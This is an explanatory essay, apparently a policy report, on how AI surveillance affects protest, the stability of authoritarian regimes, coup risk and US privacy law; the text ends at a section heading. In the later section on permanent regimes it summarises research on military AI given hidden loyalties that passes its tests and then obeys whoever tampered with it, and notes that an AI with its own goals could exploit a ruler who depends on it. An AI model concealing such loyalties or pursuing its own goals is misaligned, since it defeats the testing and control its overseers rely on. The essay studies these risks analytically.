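The full extent of the surveillance is still unknown. House Oversight Democrats (2026) have demanded the names of the officials who approved it. Three churches have asked the court to make the government release more of its records. In November 2026 they were waiting for a magistrate judge to rule, according to FOX 9's *Twin Cities churches seek more records on Operation Metro Surge surveillance*.

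## How surveillance weakens organised opposition

The agents in Minnesota spied on a movement that already existed, but surveillance can also stop people from joining one. This costs a government less, and because a protest that doesn't happen leaves no record, outsiders may never notice.

### The choice to protest

A simple model treats protest as a gamble. Let *b* be what a person gains by taking part, *p* the chance that the authorities identify and punish her, and *c* the harm the punishment does to her. She joins if:

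*b* > *p* × *c*

One extra person seldom decides whether a protest succeeds, so what a person gains from joining is mostly things like self-respect, an outlet for anger and loyalty to friends. Surveillance raises the chance that a protester will be punished. If deterrence depends on that chance multiplied by the severity of the punishment, a government that raises the chance from 1 percent to 50 percent can make the punishment 50 times milder and still deter the same person. It can then threaten people with losing their jobs instead of prison, which probably makes fewer of them angry. The Stasi's quiet methods are consistent with this.

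A large crowd normally protects its members. If police can pick out and punish 50 people, each person in a crowd of 100 faces a 50 percent risk, but in a crowd of 10,000 the risk is 0.5 percent. Face recognition weakens this protection because police can identify people from footage long after the crowd has gone home. The government still can't jail a whole city, but it could impose a lighter penalty, such as blocking bank cards, on many more people.

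Someone who protests alone cannot hide in a crowd. In 2019 the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a one-man demonstration (Anastasopoulos and Lian, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, 2026).

### How one missing person can stop a protest

Many people will protest only if enough others do, because the risk falls as the crowd grows. The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must take part before that person joins. Someone with little to lose may have a threshold of 0, and a cautious person may have a threshold of 80.

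If *r* people are protesting now, *F*(*r*) people will protest in the next round, where *F*(*r*) is the number of people with a threshold of *r* or less. The crowd stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold for how many others must riot before they join in. The thresholds run from 0, 1 and 2 up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person at 1, then the person at 2, and eventually all 100. If the person at 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the person at 0 would act alone, because everyone else would need at least two people to act first. The two crowds hold almost identical opinions, but a newspaper would report a riot in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other.

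The same arithmetic shows what arrests and fear can do to the original crowd:

| Change | People who protest |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| The person at 1 waits for two others | 1 |
| Police detain the person at 0 | 0 |
| Police detain the person at 50 | 50 |
| Police detain the person at 90 | 90 |
| Everyone's threshold doubles | 1 |

Detaining someone who would join a protest early prevents far more protest than detaining someone who would join late. Police can't observe how many others must be protesting before a person will join, but they may get a good idea of who tends to go first from past protests, private messages and records of who contacts whom. Making people more afraid in general reduces protest even if police can't tell who would join early.

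This crowd is unusually fragile because it has exactly one person at each threshold. If ten people were ready to protest alone and the other 90 had thresholds from 1 to 90, police would have to detain at least ten people to stop the protest from spreading.

Real people are also less predictable than the people in Granovetter's model. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose members sometimes joined too early or dropped out by chance. A small amount of this randomness largely removed the fragility. It could also start a protest in a group with no instigator, and both effects were stronger in larger groups. Detaining a few leaders should therefore be a less reliable way to prevent protest in a country of millions than in Granovetter's small crowd. Doubling everyone's threshold is harder for randomness to overcome, because the number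 of people willing to be in a crowd of any given size would then be only about half that size, so the crowd would tend to shrink.

Arrests can also lower other people's thresholds by making them angry. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) describes a study by Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel of well-known online activists in Saudi Arabia. Imprisoned activists criticised the government less after their release, but their followers became more hostile to it, and Google searches for the activists' names rose sharply.

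### Face recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues, tries to measure whether AI suppresses protest. The economists took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, counting demands and threats as well as protests. They also searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts for purchases from 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies. They used these contracts to find how much of the technology the police and other security agencies had bought in each prefecture, an area that usually consists of a city and its surroundings.

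Unrest in a prefecture led its security agencies to buy more surveillance technology. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, the agencies' face recognition contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, and they also bought more high-resolution cameras.

It is hard to tell whether face recognition works because police buy it where they have had trouble and may expect more, so a simple comparison could make it look like a cause of protest. The researchers therefore used the weather, which changes the likelihood of unrest by chance. An algorithm selected the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements and their combinations, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The strongest predictors involved thunder. The researchers then tested whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where police already had more face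 recognition.

One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. The same increase in a combined measure of AI and cameras reduced it by more than half, while cameras alone didn't suppress unrest. Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which suggests that the result comes from policing and not from a local enthusiasm for technology. Beraja told MIT News, in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, that the technology seems to be "effective in chilling unrest".

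However, the estimate is imprecise. The main AI result is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in two of its four versions, and only at the looser 10 percent level in the other two. In one of the weaker versions, the margin of error runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half.

A year after buying AI, police forces also hired fewer new officers, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. In Xinjiang, by contrast, the policing platform came with a huge increase in staff.

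The companies benefited as well. Two years after a firm's first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent, and some of these were for commercial customers. Such firms were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from another kind of agency. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, because unrest leads to contracts, which lead to better software, which helps suppress unrest. They do not think AI is "(yet)" the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI innovation.

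Weather is a controversial tool for this kind of research because it affects so many things at once. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies and identified 194 potential problems with using weather to isolate a single cause. According to PoliSciData's summary of the paper, these other effects could plausibly be large enough to overturn many published results.

This criticism applies most directly to the finding that unrest makes police buy AI. The finding that AI reduces unrest depends on a different assumption, that places with more police AI don't differ in any other way that changes how residents react to the weather. A city that buys face recognition might also have better drains, for example, so a storm would cause fewer grievances. The researchers controlled for income, population and government revenue, but they couldn't rule out every such difference. They also relied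 on news reports, so police who became better at suppressing news would appear to have become better at suppressing protest. The researchers think this is unlikely because censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest. Nobody appears to have replicated the study directly.

The evidence from other countries is weaker. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found that when autocracies and weak democracies import Chinese surveillance AI after unrest, their political institutions tend to deteriorate. But a government that buys surveillance AI after a protest may also be cracking down in other ways, so the technology may not be the cause.

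### More arrests and less welfare

Surveillance may also affect people who would never protest. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a ruler can prevent an uprising either by arresting determined opponents or by keeping everyone else content with welfare and public services. A ruler who can't identify those opponents has to spend money on the whole population. If surveillance identifies them, he can arrest them and has less reason to spend money on moderates who wouldn't protest without them.

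Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that reached different counties at different times. Its first phase connected population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. If a petitioner on a blacklist booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could send officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras. Xu compared how counties changed after getting the system with how other counties changed over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the system.

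| Outcome | Change relative to counties without the system |
|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | 3.6 to 11.6% more |
| Political prisoners | About 0.1 more per county per year (the average was 0.13) |
| Welfare spending | About 31 million yuan less per county per year |
| Agricultural spending | About 10 million yuan less per county per year |
| Hospital beds | 2.4% fewer |
| Pupils in primary and middle schools | No clear change |

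In counties where police had the camera system, welfare spending grew more slowly than elsewhere, and the number of political prisoners nearly doubled. By 2017, these counties no longer had more political prisoners than the others. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide.

These measures are imperfect because police budgets also pay for fighting ordinary crime, and the list of prisoners comes from human rights groups, which can't know about every case. The counties with cameras got them between 2008 and 2012, before modern face recognition, so the study is more about cheaper and better surveillance in general than about AI. Still, arrests rose in counties that the government had apparently not chosen for their security problems, which makes it more likely that the cameras caused the increase.

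Xu later ran an experiment comparing digital surveillance with surveillance by people. According to a summary from Rutgers University (2022), both kinds deterred political participation, but digital surveillance can expand quickly without much public resistance because it is less intrusive. Cameras don't make people distrust their neighbours as informers do. The deterrent may wear off, however. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance makes Chinese citizens more compliant in everyday life, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reassess the risk of breaking the rules.

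### Chilling effects in democracies

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or activity because they think someone is watching. Researchers can't observe what people decided not to say, so several of the best studies compare behaviour before and after the Snowden revelations of June 2013.

Jon Penney examined 32 months of traffic to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles, such as those on al-Qaeda and car bombs. After the Snowden revelations of June 2013, views fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the measure, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Articles on other subjects showed no similar drop. The Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier may have temporarily increased interest in terrorism, so part of the drop may reflect that interest fading.

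Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker did a similar study of Google searches in the United States and 40 of its trading partners. They asked people to rate how likely each search term was to get someone into trouble with the US government. After June 2013, searches for the riskier terms fell relative to the others, though by much less than the Wikipedia traffic Penney studied.

Elizabeth Stoycheff tested how surveillance affects speech in a 2016 experiment with 255 people. She reminded half of them, chosen at random, about government monitoring, then showed everyone an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on the Islamic State group. Among people who considered the monitoring justified, the reminder made those who thought they held a minority opinion less willing to express it. It had little such effect on people who considered the monitoring unjustified.

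Surveys produce larger numbers but are less reliable. In 2013 the writers' organisation PEN America surveyed 520 American writers, and 16 percent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance. Writers who were already worried may have been more likely to answer.

None of these studies measured whether people stayed away from protests. People lose little by skipping a Wikipedia article, so a slight worry may be enough to deter them, while someone angry enough to march will accept much more risk. Hundreds of thousands marched in Minnesota even though federal agents were collecting number plates and flying drones. Much of that surveillance was secret, so it couldn't have deterred people who didn't know about it. But if publicity about it makes hesitant people wait for slightly larger crowds before joining next time, even those small changes could greatly reduce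 turnout under the threshold model.

### Protests under heavy surveillance

In 2022, customers of several rural banks in China's Henan province lost access to their savings and planned to protest. To stop them from travelling, officials turned their health codes red. These phone passes controlled people's movement during the pandemic. An official inquiry later found that officials had done this to 1,317 depositors. Hundreds of depositors still protested in the provincial capital that July. Men in plain clothes beat them, but the next day regulators announced that they would start repaying the smaller accounts.

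In November 2022, a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi killed at least ten people. Many Chinese people blamed covid restrictions for trapping the victims, and protests broke out in cities across the country. Some protesters held up blank sheets of paper to avoid displaying forbidden words. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a surveillance system designed to identify individuals struggled to contain so many people who shared a frustration. On December 7 the government lifted most of the restrictions. The economy was suffering and the virus was already spreading, so the protests were probably only part of the reason.

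Surveillance did more damage to the protesters after China's 2022 protests than during them. The Los Angeles Times' *In China, a vast and well-funded security apparatus is ready to stifle* (2022) describes large numbers of police on the streets, checking identity documents and searching phones. Police also used phone location data to find people who had been nearby. They held Cao Zhixin, a young book editor who had attended a vigil in Beijing, for about four months. A court sentenced Kamile Wayit, a Uyghur student who had shared a video of the protests, to three years in prison. Chen Pinlin, who made a documentary about the protests, was sentenced to three and a half years. Nobody outside the government knows how many people the police detained. The protesters got the policy change they wanted, but no lasting movement emerged inside China.

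Iran's protests were much larger and bloodier. They began in September 2022, after Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police, who had arrested her over her headscarf. UN investigators reported as many as 551 deaths in the crackdown, and the authorities have since executed at least ten men in connection with the protests. The government also installed AI cameras to detect women without headscarves, but many women kept going out with their hair uncovered.

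In January 2026 millions of Iranians protested in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian call these the largest protests since the 1979 revolution, and say the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, killing perhaps more than 30,000 people. In terms of the participation model, so many people joined that identifying them individually was no longer much of a threat. The government then made the streets deadly for everyone, which it could do only because it had enough men willing to shoot.

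These cases show that heavy surveillance doesn't always prevent mass protest, but they can't show how often it does, because nobody would have heard about the protests it prevented.

### What fear hides from rulers

Fear also makes people pretend to support a government they privately oppose, which the economist Timur Kuran calls *preference falsification*. This protects the government because opponents don't realise how many others agree with them. But as Anastasopoulos and Lian point out, it can also mislead rulers about how much discontent there is. Before anyone acts, Granovetter's two crowds look the same to the police, even though a single broken window would start a riot in one of them.

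East Germany's revolution surprised nearly everyone. About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on October 9, 1989, and within a month several hundred thousand were marching there. Kuran cites a survey taken a few months later in which only 5 percent of East Germans said that a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution, while 76 percent said it had surprised them completely.

AI trained on what frightened people say may miss what they really think. The political scientist Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, described in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang found that AI censors became less accurate as censorship and repression increased. Their accuracy dropped further during crises, when people began to say what they really thought. More data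 didn't easily solve the problem, though material from freer countries could help. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also suggests that censors could train their systems on posts from X or Facebook, but warns that this has limits.

Xu's theory assumes the opposite, that rulers learn from digital surveillance who their real opponents are. Both assumptions could be right, because someone who praises the government in public may still complain to a friend in a private chat. If the government can read the chat, it learns what the person's public behaviour conceals. This works only until people realise their chats aren't private and censor themselves there too.

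Surveillance deters protest only if people know about it, but people who know they are being watched learn to hide their views. Secret surveillance is therefore better for finding opponents. Xu suggests that rulers can both deter protest and find opponents, to some extent, by publicising a few arrests as a warning while keeping the other arrests, and the surveillance behind them, secret.

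## Whether surveillance could make a government impossible to remove

A government that prevented every protest could still fall, because most dictators lose power to people inside their own regime. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings about a tenth.

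### How rulers lose power

| Cause of the ruler's fall | Leaders in Svolik's data | How AI monitoring could help the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | Noticing officers who meet, complain or move money |
| Popular uprising | 32 | Finding organisers early and identifying marchers later |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | Choosing whom to arrest and whom to buy off |
| Assassination | 20 | Spotting people who study the ruler's movements |
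| Foreign intervention | 16 | Finding spies, though it does little against an army |
| Election defeat | Not counted | Reading the opposition's plans and collecting scandals |

Since the Cold War, the share of autocrats who lose power through coups has fallen and the share who lose it through popular protest has risen, according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz in *The Foreign Policy Essay*.

The fall of a ruler often doesn't free the population. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) catalogued every breakdown of an autocratic regime between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. About half led to another autocracy. Surveillance could therefore help keep a country under dictatorship even if each dictator remained insecure.

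Their data cover 4,587 country-years and a little over 200 breakdowns, so an autocratic regime had roughly a 5 percent chance of collapsing in any given year. If the chance is *h* every year, a regime survives *n* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*n*:

| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
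| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Surveillance that cut a regime's annual risk of collapse from 5 percent to 1 percent would keep several generations under its rule, but it wouldn't come close to making the regime permanent. A permanent regime would have to block nearly every cause of collapse at once, including those that surveillance barely affects.

Elections can still remove a government that spies on its opponents. Poland's government had bought the spyware Pegasus, and in 2019 someone used it to hack the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the main opposition party's campaign. State television broadcast altered versions of his messages. The governing party won that year's election but lost power after the 2023 election.

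### People who can refuse orders

A ruler needs police officers, soldiers and clerks to carry out orders, and they may refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building, where staff and legislators barricaded the doors. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) describes a soldier who pointed his rifle at an opposition spokeswoman and backed down when she asked if he wasn't ashamed of himself. Within hours, parliament voted to end martial law.

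Senior officials held back too. Hong Jang-won, then deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that a military commander had read him a list of politicians to arrest and asked for help in tracking them, which Hong didn't provide. Yoon denied ordering the arrests. With an automated tracking system, the commander wouldn't have needed Hong's help, but he would still have needed soldiers willing to arrest the politicians.

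Tokson, a law professor, argues that automation removes this check because it reduces the number of people whose loyalty a ruler needs, and because machines don't feel shame or talk to journalists. Automating even desk work makes an illegal plan easier to keep secret. If each participant has an independent 2 percent chance of exposing the plan, a plan involving 100 people has a 13 percent chance of staying secret. If software does most of the work and only ten people are involved, the chance is 82 percent.

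A ruler can also use software to watch the people he still needs. It could read officers' messages, record who meets whom and score their obedience, as the app in Xinjiang did with local officials. Two generals who both want to defect might then never find out that they agree, because neither dares to raise the subject.

Soldiers can disobey an order without plotting beforehand. The hardliners who tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 included the head of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, which ran the country's surveillance system. But the KGB's own elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

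Surveillance can thus make it less dangerous for a ruler to depend on other people, but only machines that use force could end that dependence. The police robots that Tokson described in 2025 were far from able to do so. Some Chinese models followed a wanted person until officers arrived, and others could knock suspects over or fire a net.

### Leverage over judges, legislators and journalists

Surveillance can give a ruler damaging secrets about legislators and judges, which he can use to control the institutions that are supposed to check him without abolishing them. He may need secrets about only a handful of people. In a legislature split 104 to 96, five members who change sides create a new majority, and one judge can do the same on a court split five to four.

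Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, weakened checks on the government without AI. He bribed judges, legislators and media owners, and secretly filmed many of the payments so that the recipients couldn't expose him without exposing themselves. In a 2004 study of his records, the economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido found that he typically paid the owner of a television channel about a hundred times as much as a politician. Judges received slightly less than politicians. The payments suggest that he considered television the most dangerous check on the government.

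His recordings also helped bring him down. In September 2000, a cable channel that he hadn't bribed aired a leaked video of him paying a congressman, and Fujimori's presidency ended about two months later.

AI would make this kind of leverage easier to get, because software can search years of messages, payments and journeys for an affair, a debt or a journalist's source. It can also find offences. Tokson points out, for example, that pervasive cameras could produce evidence of speeding or jaywalking against almost everyone in an area. Under current US law, police could then arrest and search practically anyone they chose. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) predicts systems that fine people immediately for breaking any rule. Such a system would be more dangerous if officials could choose whose offences to ignore, because if it fined everyone, ministers would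 be fined too and might repeal unreasonable rules.

Fake recordings might weaken blackmail somewhat, since a judge could claim that a genuine video was made with AI. That defence wouldn't help much against bank records.

### The case that a regime could last for good

The economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) examines why the most repressive regimes of the twentieth century didn't last. In a summary for Econlib (2005), he noted that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. A leader who lived much longer, perhaps thanks to new medicine, would postpone such a change. Caplan also thought that the sight of freer and richer countries undermined these regimes, and that a world government would have no such rivals. Better surveillance would help it find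 dissenters.

Writing for Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork. In his chapter, the estimate falls to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25 percent if only one country is left. His estimate therefore depends far more on the absence of rival countries than on surveillance.

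*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) concentrates on how a small group could take power in the first place. Until now a coup has needed the cooperation of many people, but AI systems that obey one leader could replace soldiers and officials. Someone could also give military AI secret loyalties, so that it passes its tests and later obeys the person who tampered with it. A few people might also have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Most of this argument does not depend on the government monitoring ordinary citizens.

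Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, January 2026) that four tools could entrench a dictatorship: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. He thinks powerful AI could break into almost any computer system, read all the world's electronic communications, and list everyone who disagrees with the government, even people who have never said so. The last capability is the most speculative, because software that learns from what frightened people say has trouble inferring what they think.

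Amodei also considers the reply that defences will improve along with the tools. He argues that only comparably powerful AI could provide such defences, and that the country with the best AI can use it to build the next generation, so its lead may grow. Even if several powers kept one another in check, each could still repress its own population. He worries most about China's Communist Party, then about democracies with advanced AI, where a small group might bypass safeguards because AI needs so few operators. He also worries about AI companies such as his own.

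| Premise | Who relies on it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers can find opponents before they organise | Caplan, Amodei, Tokson | Surveillance |
| Rulers can detect disloyal insiders | Amodei, Tokson | Surveillance |
| Machines can replace soldiers and police | Davidson and colleagues, Amodei, Tokson | Autonomous weapons and robots |
| AI can secretly serve one person | Davidson and colleagues | Tampering with AI systems |
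| Rulers can change what people believe | Amodei | Personalised propaganda |
| The leader lives much longer | Caplan | Medicine |
| No free country remains | Caplan, Amodei | World government or conquest |

A ruler with perfect surveillance but a human army could still fall as the Moscow plotters did. A ruler with poor surveillance but a loyal robot army might survive by using more violence. Having both would be more dangerous than having either alone, because the ruler could find resistance early and use the army to crush any that surveillance missed.

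*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, alongside human extinction, because people would have no chance to learn from the mistake. That argument justifies attention to the danger even if such a regime is unlikely, but it isn't evidence that one will arise.

### Why such a regime might still fall

Whoever runs a ruler's surveillance system also learns the ruler's habits and secrets. In 1979 Kim Jae-gyu, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, shot President Park Chung-hee dead at a dinner. In 1987 Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had run Tunisia's security services, had doctors declare President Habib Bourguiba unfit for office and took his place.

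Many rulers protect themselves by setting up several agencies that watch one another. In a 2016 book comparing Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines, Sheena Greitens found that divided agencies gathered worse intelligence and used more violence, because they were less able to tell opponents from everyone else. Rivalry between agencies may therefore stop a ruler from building one complete surveillance system, but it doesn't necessarily benefit citizens.

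An AI system that reported only to the ruler might let him combine the surveillance data without creating a powerful security chief. He would then depend on the AI and on the engineers who maintain it. A commenter on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who seizes power with AI must trust it, and can't easily also use people to control it. An AI system with goals of its own could exploit that.

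Subordinates can also mislead their ruler. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local officials hide alerts when the leadership demands stability and inflate them when it demands vigilance, while companies exaggerate their software's reliability. The ruler also has to balance false alarms against missed opponents, which they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach".

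Surveillance probably can't give a government perfect information, but a ruler can stay in power without it. During the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, Chinese officials reported huge harvests that didn't exist. The state took grain based on these reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Mao nevertheless led the country until he died in 1976.

Rulers can also check what their officials tell them. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about a third. A president could use the same method to catch a governor who lies about the economy, though it wouldn't reveal whether the governor was loyal.

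Better information might prevent some of the blunders that bring dictators down. Daniel Treisman's *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and found that rulers' deliberate choices could explain at most about a third of them. In most of the others, rulers who wanted to keep power made mistakes, such as calling an election or starting a war they then lost. But many of these rulers were overconfident, and a surveillance system that appears to capture everything could make overconfidence worse.

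Caplan's argument about succession has mixed support. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz counted 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and the regime survived in 92 percent of cases. North Korea's ruling family has passed on power twice. The Soviet and Chinese regimes outlived Stalin and Mao but became much less murderous, so a leader's death may be more likely to soften a regime than to end it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could prevent even this softening, because software can preserve a founder's goals exactly and enforce them for as long as it runs. This would work only if the founder's successors could not switch the software off.

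Repression is also expensive, and it drives away the skills and trust that an economy needs. According to Center for Humane Technology (2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari has suggested that centralised power, which was too difficult and costly with older technology, may become the more efficient arrangement with AI. Nobody has tested this on a whole economy. In any case, poverty doesn't reliably remove dictators. North Korea's regime survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Automation could make rulers even less vulnerable, because strikes have little force if machines do the work.

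Citizens can use AI too. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that AI increases the power of whoever uses it, and that legislators could use it to draft laws without lobbyists and to hear from more of their constituents. After the disputed 2020 election in Belarus, an activist showed how face recognition could identify masked riot police, and hackers later stole the government's passport database and recordings of police phone calls. But exposing the police doesn't help much if they have no reason to fear prosecution, and President Alexander Lukashenko stayed in power because his security forces remained loyal and Russia supported him.

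### Bostrom's case for pervasive surveillance

Some people might accept a higher risk of permanent dictatorship if the alternative were the destruction of civilisation. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

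Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't have kept the secret for long or eliminated those materials, and a few people would have blown up cities.

The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

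- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems when countries' vital interests conflict.
- People have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Punishment doesn't deter the few people willing to cause mass destruction, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual. If they are one person in a million, there are about 8,000 of them worldwide. Police who caught 99 percent would still miss 80, each of whom might destroy a city, so prevention would have to be almost perfect.

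Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings in real time. If something looks suspicious, an officer watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. Staffing it might be feasible too. If each tag caused one false alarm a year and each alarm took ten minutes to review, about 460,000 officers would have to be on duty each day. It is much less certain that software could recognise preparations for a kind of attack nobody had tried before.

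The argument for such a system depends on several conditions besides a black ball. Controls on materials and protective technology must be insufficient. Preparations for an attack must be visible, take long enough for police to intervene, and look different from ordinary work. Every country must take part, since one unmonitored country could be enough for a disaster. Governments must build the system in advance, because warning might come only days or hours before the first attack.

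Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or give an overall verdict on surveillance. He suggests that governments could build the system without using it fully, but admits this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", where a later ruler only has to switch it on. He replies that building the system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis.

The main objection to surveillance is that it could make a government impossible to remove. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a forum post whose author admits to low confidence, rejects worldwide surveillance for now partly because it would make permanent totalitarianism more likely. Caplan had warned on Econlib that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could cause a greater one. He estimates that moving from many countries to one raises the chance of lasting totalitarianism from 0.1 to 25 percent, so the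 move would be justified only if the catastrophe it prevented were very likely.

A government can also cause the disaster itself. The Soviet Union had an enormous secret police force and a huge illegal biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The KGB confiscated medical records, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. This fits the claim in Caplan's chapter, discussed in Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that totalitarian regimes are worse at foreseeing disasters, though in some ways better at dealing with those they take seriously.

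Some groups do want mass death. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 13 people. The sect had already killed people with sarin in Matsumoto the year before, and police had found traces of sarin near one of its compounds months before the subway attack. An ordinary investigation might have prevented that attack without monitoring everyone in Japan.

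### Monitoring without a single controller

Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures in the fields that seem most likely to produce a technology that would by default destroy civilization. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain biology laboratories and track dangerous materials. They could also require customers to order DNA from a few closely monitored companies instead of buying machines to make it themselves. Governments would then be watching some laboratories and suppliers instead of eight billion people, and the records would be of little use against a protest movement. Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may work only for a while.

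One proposal for broader monitoring is "structured transparency", in which several independent parties would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. For example, recordings might stay encrypted unless a court, a parliamentary committee and a privacy regulator each supplied part of the key. A ruler would then have to control all three, though Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief under Alberto Fujimori, corrupted people in several institutions at once.

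Shared control is also slow, which is a problem if police have only minutes to stop an attack. The software could scan everything automatically, with permission required only when it found something, but then whoever writes its definition of "suspicious" would have great power. A government could add strike organisers to the definition with a routine update, so the independent parties would need to approve changes to the software as well as requests to see the recordings.

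## What the law permits and forbids

Many democracies require a judge or another independent body to approve some kinds of surveillance. Whether a record gets that protection often depends more on how the agency obtained it than on how much it reveals.

### The Fourth Amendment and the third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans "unreasonable searches and seizures" by the government. A judge may issue a warrant only with probable cause, meaning a good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what officers may search and seize. Courts once decided whether a search had occurred mainly by asking whether officers had physically intruded on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled that the FBI had carried out a search by bugging the outside of a phone booth. Since then, a search has also included any intrusion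 on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict government information-gathering that isn't a search, however many people it affects. In the 1970s the Supreme Court put the collection of many records held by companies into this category. It held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that a customer has no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cheques and deposit slips his bank keeps, because he gave the bank the information voluntarily and took the risk that the bank would pass it to the government. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials.

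This rule, the third-party doctrine, became much more important once companies held records of almost everything people do. The secret court that approved the NSA's phone records programme relied on *Smith*. *Miller* helps explain why ICE could demand records of the Sunrise Movement's wire transfers without going to a judge.

### *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*

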